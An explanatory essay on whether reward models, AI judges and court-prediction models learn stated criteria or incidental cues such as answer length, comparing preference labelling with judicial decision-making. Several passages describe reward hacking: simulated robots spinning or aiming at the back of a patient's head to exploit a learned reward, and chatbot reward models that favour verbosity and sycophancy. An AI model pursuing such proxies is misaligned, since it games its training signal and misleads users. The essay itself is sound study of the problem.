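# Do models trained to predict human verdicts follow the stated criteria or incidental cues?

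## Stated criteria, incidental cues and the models that predict verdicts

Chatbot developers train their systems partly on human verdicts, meaning recorded judgements used as labels. They pay people to compare pairs of answers under a written guideline, fit a model to these choices, and use the model's scores to train the chatbot. Legal researchers similarly fit models to past court rulings to forecast new ones. Labellers work from the guideline and judges from statutes and precedents, but the model is often trained on their verdicts without being given these standards. It then has to infer them, and may instead learn a feature that correlates with the verdicts, such as the length of an answer or the face of a defendant.

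In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), the US Supreme Court upheld a state minimum wage for women against a due process challenge by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts voted with the majority, though less than a year earlier he had voted against a similar law from New York. The Constitution had not changed between the two decisions, but Franklin Roosevelt had won re-election by a landslide and proposed adding justices to the Court, which kept striking down New Deal laws. Roberts later gave a legal explanation, that New York had not asked the Court to overrule the precedent in its way, and the justices had taken their private vote before Roosevelt announced the plan. Still, the switch became a standard example for people who doubt that law alone decides cases. *Two Views of the Legal Cathedral* (Regier, 2022) recounts how the political scientist Glendon Schubert used game theory to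 analyse the run-up to the switch as strategy.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes part of the guideline that labellers used to compare chatbot answers for the chip company NVIDIA. Labellers were to consider first whether an answer does what the prompt asks, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They were to penalise needless verbosity and pick the shorter answer if everything else was equal. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis and how light affects it. Both answers are correct, but one is three short paragraphs and the other is more than twice as long, with a numbered list and bullet points. The longer one wins slightly, for its formatting and additional facts. That is a defensible reading of the guideline, but a labeller who simply likes long answers would have given the same label.

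### From a guideline to a score

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Developers write guidelines for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers interpret the guidelines and choose between answers. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how preferable the answer is. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores. If a cue raises the score, this step rewards the chatbot for supplying it.

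The guidelines can be elaborate. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* from about 40,000 comparisons, in which more than 6,400 labellers rated pairs of answers on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Applying the instructions takes judgement. Suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right, even though the first has two errors and the second has only one. Three to five people labelled each pair and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three labels that were closest to one another and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely.

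This filtering substantially raised agreement between labellers in the earlier HelpSteer2 comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after filtering, and 0.878 after the team also dropped ties. So the training pairs are largely those on which people agree, and they may agree because they share a guideline or because they share a taste. Each comparison is reduced to a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one.

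To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. They fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

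P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Training reduces the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. That loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect its parameters most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward and treats the result as a proxy rather than an absolute measure.

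The guideline appears nowhere in this formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that the training objective captures which answer won, but not which quality decided it. The objective also leaves out the labellers' written justifications. Some versions of the loss give extra weight to pairs on which labellers saw a large difference, which adds how much better the winner was but still not why. In this set-up a guideline can affect the model only by affecting the labels. If NVIDIA's team had handed out a quite different guideline and somehow received the same labels, the same training would have produced the same reward model.

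### Reward models and AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict in words, often with written criteria in its prompt. The conclusions we can draw from the presence of these criteria depend on whether developers have also trained the judge on human verdicts.

Models that are given the stated criteria may still learn mostly from the verdicts. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained a judge model with the labelling guideline in its prompt. During training, the judge predicted helpfulness ratings and a preference for each pair of responses, and it lost one point for every point by which a prediction differed from the human figure. It lost 100 points for a badly formatted reply. The reward depended on agreement with people and did not measure whether the judge had applied the guideline to reach its predictions.

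The distinction matters in practice because it is easy to choose the right one of two answers for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared critiques written by several AI judges with critiques by human labellers of the same pairs. Judges often picked the right answer but gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small open model. A critique counted as flawed if another language model rated it too unlike the human one, so some sound reasons that the labeller didn't mention may have counted as flaws. The models also date from 2025. On mathematics problems, however, Wang and colleagues found hardly any such mismatch, and they attributed this to the number of possible answers. Random guessing gets half of all preference pairs right but rarely solves an equation.

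A judge that is only prompted has not been trained on verdicts for the task at hand. It relies on the criteria, the case and its earlier training. For a commercial chatbot, that training typically includes human preferences, so it too has been influenced by human judgments before it reads the criteria. Verdicts from one kind of judge can also become training data for another. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the labels in preference data often come from AI judges. A reward model trained on such labels predicts another model's verdicts, and human verdicts only indirectly.

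### When a cue is incidental

Stated criteria are the standards that the person judging is told to apply. An incidental cue is a feature that helps predict the verdict but that the stated criteria do not count as a reason for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues make this distinction more precise with a formal model. In their model, each answer has a list of qualities z₁, z₂, … (accuracy, coherence, politeness, length and so on), and each quality has a weight w₁, w₂, … for a given comparison. The ideal score is the weighted sum of the qualities. A guideline then roughly specifies the weights, and an incidental cue is a quality that should have zero weight but still correlates with the label.

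In some cases, the cue is clearly incidental. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who reward confidence when the answer is wrong, which no sensible guideline would tell them to do.

Length is much harder to classify as a stated criterion or an incidental cue. Under the HelpSteer3 guideline, verbosity "should have no direct impact on preference ranking" in most cases. Labellers are to mark down padding as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of completeness, and to use length itself only to break ties, in favour of the shorter answer. Yet Wang and colleagues found words related to length in 31.2% of the labellers' justifications. This figure doesn't establish how many verdicts broke the rule, because the search terms included "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive" as well as "concise" and "verbose", and a labeller who praises an answer as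 thorough may well be talking about completeness.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the ambiguity arises because a longer answer contains more information and so is more likely to contain what the labeller wanted. Length is then evidence of a better answer, even though it does not itself make the answer better. A model that uses length as a cue need not be making a statistical mistake. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that the surface cues one reward model had come to exploit did predict the chosen answer in the training data.

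Whether a cue is incidental depends on the instructions raters receive. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) asked paid online workers to judge answers on two equally weighted criteria, helpfulness and suitable length. A worker who prefers the answer of more fitting length, all else being equal, follows those instructions. Under the HelpSteer3 guideline, the same preference would be hard to justify unless the length had made an answer less clear or less complete.

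### Courts as a comparison

Courts have faced a similar problem for longer, and their records are better. Their criteria are public, in statutes and precedents, and so are their verdicts and, in many cases, their reasons. Preference datasets seldom include reasons. Political scientists have also spent decades measuring the gap between the criteria judges are supposed to apply and how they vote.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examine how far labellers resemble judges. Both apply broad principles to unforeseen situations and have to weigh principles that conflict. But a judge decides a few weighty cases within a system of precedent and review, where later courts can correct mistakes. A labeller makes many small choices that hardly anyone reviews, and a model trained on them can repeat the result across millions of conversations.

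In the official account of judging, called the legal model, the judge takes the facts, finds the rule in statute or precedent, and applies it. American lawyers of the later nineteenth century held a strict version, formalism, which treated legal reasoning as rather like mathematics. *Judicial Politics, the Rule of Law and the Future of an Ermine Myth* (Geyh, 2010) traces the reaction against it. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a judgement about the worth of competing policies lies behind the logical form of a decision. In the 1920s the legal realists, a group of law professors at Columbia and Yale, argued that scholars should study what judges do and spend less time on the principles judges cite. The movement had faded in the law schools by the end of the 1930s, but political scientists took up its empirical side. In the 1940s C. Herman Pritchett noted that some Supreme Court justices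 reached opposite conclusions from the same facts and law, and he explained the splits by the justices' policy preferences. The attitudinal model, which holds that justices vote according to their ideology, grew out of that work. By 2010 Geyh saw legal scholars and political scientists moving toward a consensus that law and other influences both matter.

In court, incidental cues are extralegal factors, such as a judge's ideology or a defendant's appearance. The line between legal and extralegal factors is also open to dispute. Regier argues that political scientists could present their findings as exposures only because they assumed that judges should follow rules rigidly. By the 1950s, many law professors held that judges should consider a law's purposes and weigh competing values, which would make much of what the political scientists called extralegal part of a judge's job. Geyh goes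 further and defends some extralegal influences as a useful guide to the discretion that judges cannot avoid. Neither argument justifies deciding a case by the defendant's appearance.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether people follow the stated criteria, whether a model follows the people, and whether the model follows the criteria are three separate questions, and answering two of them does not settle the third. Suppose labellers depart from their guideline on 10 of 100 pairs, and a model trained on their verdicts disagrees with them on 10. If it disagrees exactly where they went wrong, it follows the guideline on all 100 pairs. If it disagrees only where they were right, it goes against the guideline on 20. A developer who reports that a reward model predicts 90% of held-out human choices has shown how often the model matches people, but not how often either follows the criteria.

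Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o assess pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset against 21 principles, one at a time. Where at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, the human label went against the principles in 28.9% of pairs. Three reward models trained on such labels did so less often, in 21.0% to 22.9% of pairs, as would be expected if some of the human departures were random errors that average out in training. The gap was less consistent on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the rate was 14.4% for the people and between 13.1% and 18.3% for the reward models.

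However, the human figures do not show how often labellers disobeyed their instructions, because the standard was GPT-4o's reading of principles from a separate project. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful, so they had hardly any stated criterion to break. A test of whether labellers follow instructions has to use the instructions they were given.

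## What a model trained on verdicts can and cannot learn

Suppose a developer pads a chatbot's answer with sentences that add nothing, and the reward model's score goes up. The labellers may prefer padded answers too, and the model may have learned that preference from their verdicts. Or the labellers may have paid no attention to length, and the model may use it anyway because long answers in the training data tended to be better. Most of the winning answers may also have come from one wordy chatbot, so that the model uses length as a sign of where an answer came from. The remedy depends on the cause, since telling labellers to ignore padding helps only if they prefer it.

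### How a cue gets into a model

In inherited reliance, the model uses a cue because the people it learned from used it. If bail judges react to a defendant's face, a model whose input includes a picture predicts their rulings more accurately if it uses the face too. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) gave an algorithm only the pixels of defendants' mug shots. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in whom judges jailed.

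In proxy reliance, the model uses a cue because it correlates with merit and is easier to detect. This can happen even when every label is correct. For example, a labeller may check a proof line by line, while the model can estimate only roughly whether the proof is right. But the model can measure the proof's length exactly, and if longer proofs are more often complete, length improves its prediction.

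Leakage means that the input contains traces of the outcome, or of how the data were made. A court's summary of the facts may well contain such traces if the judge wrote it after deciding the case. Preference data can leak when the winning answers come from one chatbot and the losing answers from another, because a model can learn to recognise each chatbot's habits, which won't help it judge answers from other sources. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared training on a fixed pair of chatbots with training on answers from a pool of models that a judge had ranked. The prompts and the difference in quality between winners and losers were the same in both settings, yet the accuracy with which the trained models told winners from losers differed by about 27%. The paper attributes this to the fixed pair exposing systematic signals beyond the intended preference.

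Proxies and leaks can be hard to tell apart, because a better chatbot may also write longer answers. In practice, a proxy holds across more datasets than a leak does. Length may go along with completeness in most collections of answers, whereas the habits of two particular chatbots predict the label only in a dataset built from their answers.

### Influences that the input does not record

The American jurist Jerome Frank held that factors peculiar to each judge often matter more than political, economic or moral biases. People caricature this view as saying that justice depends on what the judge had for breakfast. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* puts such influences in a prediction model's error term, the part of the verdict that the recorded facts cannot account for.

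Suppose hungry judges are harsher, though the evidence for this is disputed. If their hunger is unrelated to anything in the case file, a model given only the file cannot reproduce its effect. The harsher and more lenient rulings average out over many cases, and the model learns how a judge in an average state of hunger would rule. Comparing answers removes even more of these effects, because a bad mood that lowers a labeller's opinion of both answers equally leaves the difference between them unchanged.

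The effect of hunger no longer averages out when something in the input correlates with it. If the file records the hour of the hearing, the model can use the hour as a proxy for hunger. Suppose one standard deviation of hunger lowers the verdict by 0.4, and hunger and the hour correlate at 0.7. If the hour is unrelated to everything else in the file, a linear model gives the standardized hour a weight of −0.4 × 0.7 = −0.28. The model has then learned a passing influence that the file doesn't record.

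A labeller's hidden state can also change how they respond to a cue that the input does record. For example, tired labellers might mark long answers down by 0.2 for each standard deviation of length, while rested labellers ignore length. If each group provides half the labels and the input doesn't record who was tired, the model learns the average penalty of 0.1 and applies it to every answer.

Some of the error term reflects legitimate information that never reached the file, such as how a witness held up under questioning. If a model predicts a judge badly, that is therefore weak evidence that the judge is arbitrary.

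### A cue that the people ignored

Proxy reliance is easiest to see in a small regression. Let the verdict be a number

y = βm + γc,

where m is merit under the stated criteria and c is an incidental cue. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. People give merit the weight β and the cue the weight γ. If γ = 0, they ignore the cue.

The model receives the exact value of the cue but only a noisy measure of merit, x = m + e, where e is a random error unrelated to merit or the cue. The reliability λ is the share of the variance of x that comes from merit, so x has variance 1/λ. When λ = 1, x measures merit exactly, and as λ falls towards 0, x approaches pure noise.

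Now fit the best linear prediction of the verdict, ax + bc, on unlimited data. At the optimum the leftover error is uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

a/λ + bρ = β + γρ

aρ + b = βρ + γ

The second equation rearranges to b = γ + ρ(β − a). The model's weight on the cue is the people's own weight plus a fraction ρ of whatever weight merit has lost. Substituting this into the first equation gives

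weight on merit: a = βλ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

weight on the cue: b = γ + βρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

When β = 1, γ = 0, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, people judge on merit alone, but the model gives merit a weight of 0.43 and the cue a weight of 0.29. The table shows how the weights change with reliability when people ignore the cue.

| Reliability λ | Merit (ρ = 0.5) | Cue (ρ = 0.5) | Merit (ρ = 0.9) | Cue (ρ = 0.9) |
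|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

A correlation between cue and merit does no harm by itself, as the top row shows. It does harm only if the reading is also unreliable, though a little unreliability is enough when the correlation is high.

With the weights in the example, raising the cue by three standard deviations adds as much to the score as raising merit by two. If the cue is length, a chatbot can make up for a much worse answer by writing a much longer one.

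On data like the training data, though, the cue makes the model more accurate. Its predictions leave 43% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained, compared with 50% for the best model that ignores the cue. A developer who picks models by their accuracy on held-out verdicts will therefore pick the one that uses the cue. If the cue is no longer correlated with merit, that model's error rises to 59% of the original variance, and if the correlation reverses to −0.5, it rises to 76%. The error of the model that ignores the cue stays at 50% in both cases.

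The formula also shows that the weight a model gives the cue is not enough to identify where that weight came from. A model with perfect reading, trained on people who give the cue a weight of 0.29, gives it the same weight as the model in the example, whose labellers ignored it. The labellers' own weighting and the model's imperfect reading can also push the weight in opposite directions. If the labellers followed a guideline against padding and penalized length slightly, with γ = −0.1, the model in the example would still reward length, with a weight of about 0.19.

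Real reward models differ from the linear case in several ways. A model's reliability varies with what it is judging, so its reliance on cues should vary too. It may be good at spotting rudeness but poor at checking proofs, for example. A cue may also matter to people only in some cases, as when a guideline uses length to break ties. A linear model turns this rule into a small length preference in every case, while a neural network may or may not learn the rule itself. Finally, a model can use a feature that the criteria count but get its effect on verdicts wrong, for instance by treating more detail as always better when people liked it only up to a point.

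### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A model that learns from a person's verdicts can be more accurate than the person. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) set out the conditions under which this happens and tested them on a diagnostic task. Models of the clinicians were generally more valid than the clinicians. This held even when Goldberg built the models from a small set of cases and compared model and clinician on new ones. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called the method judgmental bootstrapping.

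A model trained on a judge's verdicts can track merit more closely than the judge does, because people are inconsistent. Suppose a judge's verdict is y = m + 0.3c + u, where m is merit, c is an incidental cue and u is random variation. All three are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The judge's verdicts then correlate with merit at 0.69. A model with enough data and a reliable measure of merit learns m + 0.3c without the random variation, so its predictions correlate with merit at 0.96.

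The model reproduces the steady bias of 0.3 in full, and the cue accounts for more of the variance in its verdicts (8%) than in the judge's (4%). When two cases differ only in the cue, chance would often determine which one the judge ranks higher, whereas the model ranks the same one higher every time. Averaging over many judges removes the biases on which they differ but keeps those they share.

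Leaving out a judge's departures from habit improves a model's predictions only if those departures are unrelated to merit. If the judge has good reasons for them that are missing from the model's inputs, leaving them out makes the predictions worse.

A model that beats the judge has not necessarily captured how the judge decides. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights also did better than real judges, provided each input was coded so that it rose or fell steadily with the outcome. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* argues for weighting every input equally and discusses the use of such a formula to choose a bullet for the Denver police. In tasks like these, a model could beat the experts by consistently applying weights with the right signs.

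Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test on bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The team trained one model to predict that outcome and another, the "predicted judge", to predict whether judges would release the defendant. The predicted judge learned from the defendants' files and the judges' decisions, not from who later failed to appear.

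Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, and asked whom a stricter judge should also jail. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. If they had instead chosen the additional defendants whom a model trained to predict judges' decisions rated most likely to be jailed, they would have needed to jail only 4.7 points more for the same reduction. Jailing 6.6 points more in this way would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%.

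Pooling many judges' opinions could explain such a result, so the team also built separate models of individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that influences on judges beyond the recorded facts, such as mood or the defendant's appearance, were on balance noise. The files contained no photographs. If they had, the mug-shot experiment suggests that some of that noise would have been predictable and the models would have reproduced it.

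The predicted judge achieved only about half the gain of the model trained on failures to appear. Both used the same information, so much of the remaining gap must come from how judges typically weigh what is in the file, which a model of judges reproduces. That weighting may be a mistake, or some judges may be deliberately sparing people with jobs or families, whatever the statute says. We can't tell which from release decisions alone.

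### Separating values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

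An observer cannot work out what a person values from behaviour alone. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner (a rule that turns values into behaviour) always links the two, even if it is only the planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person values. For example, a labeller who always picks the longer answer may value length and choose well, value brevity and choose badly every time, or value nothing and pick long answers out of habit. All three descriptions fit every choice the labeller has made or will make, so no amount of data on those choices can show which is right.

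Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that this preference favours the wrong descriptions. Any description that fits the behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so it can hardly be shorter than the behaviour itself. Crude descriptions, such as "this person wants exactly what they do" or "this person always does the opposite of what they want", add almost nothing to that minimum. A description that people would find reasonable is longer because it has to specify when and how strongly each bias operates. Reversing both the values and the planner of a reasonable description also produces one of about the same length with the opposite values.

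The paper proves in one line that many descriptions fit the same behaviour. Its claim about simplicity depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the reasonable description is the shortest. The paper conjectures that reasonable descriptions are complex, and supports this with examples such as the difficulty of explaining why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

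One reply is that people judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Another reply is that biases are the best use of limited brainpower, so an observer who knew the limits could infer the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely hard in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

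Several assumptions would narrow the possibilities. Some researchers have specified particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and estimated them together with the preferences. One can also assume that people are close to rational and let the data correct the details, or assume that people choose the better option more often the better it is, and otherwise err at random. Using the Bradley–Terry formula to recover values from choices relies on this last assumption. The formula treats inconsistency as error and every steady tendency as a preference, so a labeller who is regularly taken in by confident writing counts as someone who values confidence.

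Kleinberg and colleagues needed an assumption of this kind to argue that New York's judges were making mistakes. They cited a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more closely. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that the judges would have had no reason to change if they had already been achieving what they wanted. This is plausible, but it assumes that the judges changed because they learned something rather than because they felt obliged to comply.

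Stated criteria help here because they are independent of the labellers' behaviour. If a guideline rules out length as a criterion, a preference for long answers is an error, regardless of how the labeller feels about it. The criteria therefore establish what the model should learn, but not what the labellers value. They don't help where instructions leave people to their own intuitions, as Anthropic's largely did.

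### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Even when labels follow the criteria exactly, a reward model can predict nearly all of them and still be a bad guide for training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label pairs of robot movements. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 labelled pairs, then trained the robot to maximise that learned reward. The table compares these robots with robots trained on the true reward.

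| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the training data, and the learned reward gave the spinning arm about 45 points and a robot that reached the target properly about 3. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Distance is a legitimate criterion in this task, but nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of closeness.

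When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food on the spoon from the reward model's input, the feeding robot's success rate dropped from 97% to 4%. The learned reward put more weight on the distance to the mouth, which was still in the input, and on a joint angle and arm movements that have no bearing on the true reward. The regression predicts this shift when merit is harder to infer from the input. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted input succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot itself could do the task without the missing information.

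A model can have trouble learning a criterion even when its input contains the information needed to apply it. In the scratching task, that information was spread over many measurements. The reward model failed, even with more data and a larger network, until the team added a single input that indicated whether the robot had scratched.

Held-out accuracy revealed little of this. With some kinds of random label error, it was as high as or higher than with perfect labels, even though the robots did far worse. The held-out pairs came from the same kinds of movement as the training pairs, but a robot that maximises a reward tends towards movements that neither set contains. These were small networks in simple simulations, but later work describes similar shortcuts in reward models for chatbots. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists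 verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why models rely on incidental cues. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If scores are weighted sums of features, DPO amounts to the same logistic regression used to train a reward model, fitted to the differences between the two answers' features. They distinguish core features, which determine how good an answer is, from spurious ones, which do not.

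The result is simplest with one feature of each kind. For every pair, subtract the loser's merit from the winner's, and do the same for the cue. Let μₘ and μ_c be the average differences, Sₘₘ the average squared difference in merit, and Sₘ_c the average product of the two differences. As long as the gaps between scores stay small, training settles on a weight for the cue that is proportional to

Sₘₘμ_c − Sₘ_cμₘ.

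The first term is the mean spurious bias, which arises when winners have more of the cue on average. The second comes from core-spurious correlation, which arises when differences in the cue correlate with differences in merit across pairs. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style between winners and losers, but this does not remove the second term, which can remain when that average is zero. The formula implies that if longer answers tend to be better but winners and losers have the same average length, the model will learn to penalise length.

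Moya and colleagues prove that if either source is present, the cue "generically" gets some weight, meaning except in special cases where the terms cancel. In one important case, labels depend only on merit through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model reads merit perfectly. The winner's average lead in any feature is then proportional to how closely that feature varies with merit, so μₘ = kSₘₘ and μ_c = kSₘ_c for some k, and the two terms cancel. The top row of the regression table shows the same result. In a linear model with unlimited data, a lasting weight on the cue therefore requires more than correlation with merit, such as unreliable reading of merit, a taste among the labellers or a leak.

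Real training runs may also stop before the terms have cancelled. In the first training step, the weights move in proportion to the average differences between winners and losers. If winners have more of a cue on average, it gains weight immediately, whatever the reason for the difference.

More data of the same kind does not reduce the error caused by a change in conditions. Moya and colleagues separate this from the error caused by having too few examples, which shrinks as the dataset grows. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the team's post explaining the paper, describes a neural network they trained on artificial data and tested with the spurious correlations reversed. The network picked the better option about 25% of the time, worse than guessing, and stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

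They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Only price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but in training, irrelevant features such as the building's age and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time under training conditions, 74% when the correlation was absent and 64% when it was reversed. Since 64% is still above chance, the real criteria usually outweighed the cues. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the task in which a hotel's quality also includes a fixed random component. The irrelevant features can then carry information about the winner that price, distance and rating lack, which is one way to prevent the terms from cancelling.

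The theory assumes that people's preferences do not respond to the spurious features, so it excludes the possibility that a model inherits its reliance on those features from people. A commenter on the post raised the case of labels that reflect what looks good at a glance. The team's remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers with random labels, which requires someone who can tell that the answers are equally good. The team agreed that if even the most careful judgement available is mistaken, the method cannot make a model better than that judgement.

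## Political and personal influences on judges' decisions

A model can learn a cue from human verdicts only if the people who gave them used it. Since Pritchett began counting Supreme Court votes in the 1940s, researchers have asked whether judges use cues from outside the law, and they have studied the judge's own politics more than any other cue.

### The attitudinal model

In the attitudinal model, Supreme Court justices vote according to their ideology. The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth presented its best-known form in books published in 1993 and 2002. In their summary, William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was extremely conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was extremely liberal. *The Intersection of Judicial Attitudes and Litigant Selection Theories* (Yates and Coggins, 2009) lists the conditions that leave justices free to vote this way: they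 serve for life, no higher court can overturn them, they have no higher judicial post to seek, and they choose which cases to hear. Few other judges are in that position, and Segal and Spaeth do not apply the full model to lower courts.

Epstein and Waterbury (2020) point out in *Judicial Behavior* that studies of a single court can't show whether these conditions matter. Comparing countries is one way to find out. Argentina's constitution also lets judges keep their posts during good behaviour, but new governments there routinely removed their predecessors' judges. Gretchen Helmke found that Argentine judges began to rule against a government once it was losing power, which is hard to explain by their policy preferences alone.

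A test of the model needs a measure of ideology that does not come from the justices' votes, because using those votes to infer ideology and then using ideology to explain the votes would be circular. Segal and Albert Cover therefore scored justices using newspaper editorials that had discussed their political attitudes when they were nominees. Segal and Spaeth compared these Segal-Cover scores with the share of liberal votes that each justice cast in civil liberties cases between 1953 and 1999. The correlation was 0.76, so the scores accounted for about 57% of the variation between justices.

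This is a strong result for a score based on newspaper editorials, but it describes justices' averages, not individual cases. If three justices voted liberally in 48%, 50% and 52% of cases, and their ideology scores were spaced in the same way, the correlation would be perfect. Yet replacing the most conservative of them with the most liberal would add only four liberal votes per hundred cases. Real justices are much further apart, but the correlation still shows little about how many outcomes ideology decides, only how well it ranks the justices.

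In a 2003 symposium in the newsletter *Law and Courts*, the political scientist Howard Gillman objected that Segal and Spaeth had tested the model mostly on issues that divide liberals from conservatives. They replied that they had used civil liberties cases because the editorials were mostly about civil liberties. They then repeated the analysis on all the Court's decisions since 1953, and the correlation fell only from 0.758 to 0.757.

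That rebuts the charge that they had picked favourable cases. But a correlation across all kinds of case can't show that ideology matters equally in each, and their own book suggests that it doesn't. When the Rehnquist Court reviewed the decisions of federal agencies, all but four of the justices who regularly took part sided with the agency at least half the time, whether its action was liberal or conservative. Ideology was also an imperfect guide to votes on whether laws were constitutional. Rehnquist voted to strike down 40% of the liberal laws that came before him and Marshall 21%, as the model predicts. Yet Antonin Scalia, another conservative, voted to strike down 38% of the conservative laws.

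### Whether ideology is outside the law

For decades this research had little effect on lawyers. In *Path Dependence in Studies of Legal Decision Making*, Braman and Pickerill (2017) describe how judges and law professors dismissed it as the work of number crunchers who did not understand legal reasoning, while the political scientists paid little attention to what lawyers said.

Harry Edwards, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, has criticized the studies. In a summary of his views published by the D.C. Bar, he objects that researchers treat case outcomes as raw data and correlate them with a judge's presumed politics, often just the party of the appointing president, without considering the reasoning in the opinions. In a longer article, Edwards and Michael Livermore argue that such regressions leave out the applicable law, the record of the case and the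 judges' deliberations.

A study can estimate the effect of ideology accurately without measuring the law. Justices who vote on the same case face the same statute and precedents, and where a court assigns cases at random, liberal and conservative judges receive equally strong claims on average. But such a study can't show that ideology matters more than the law, because it doesn't measure how much the law matters.

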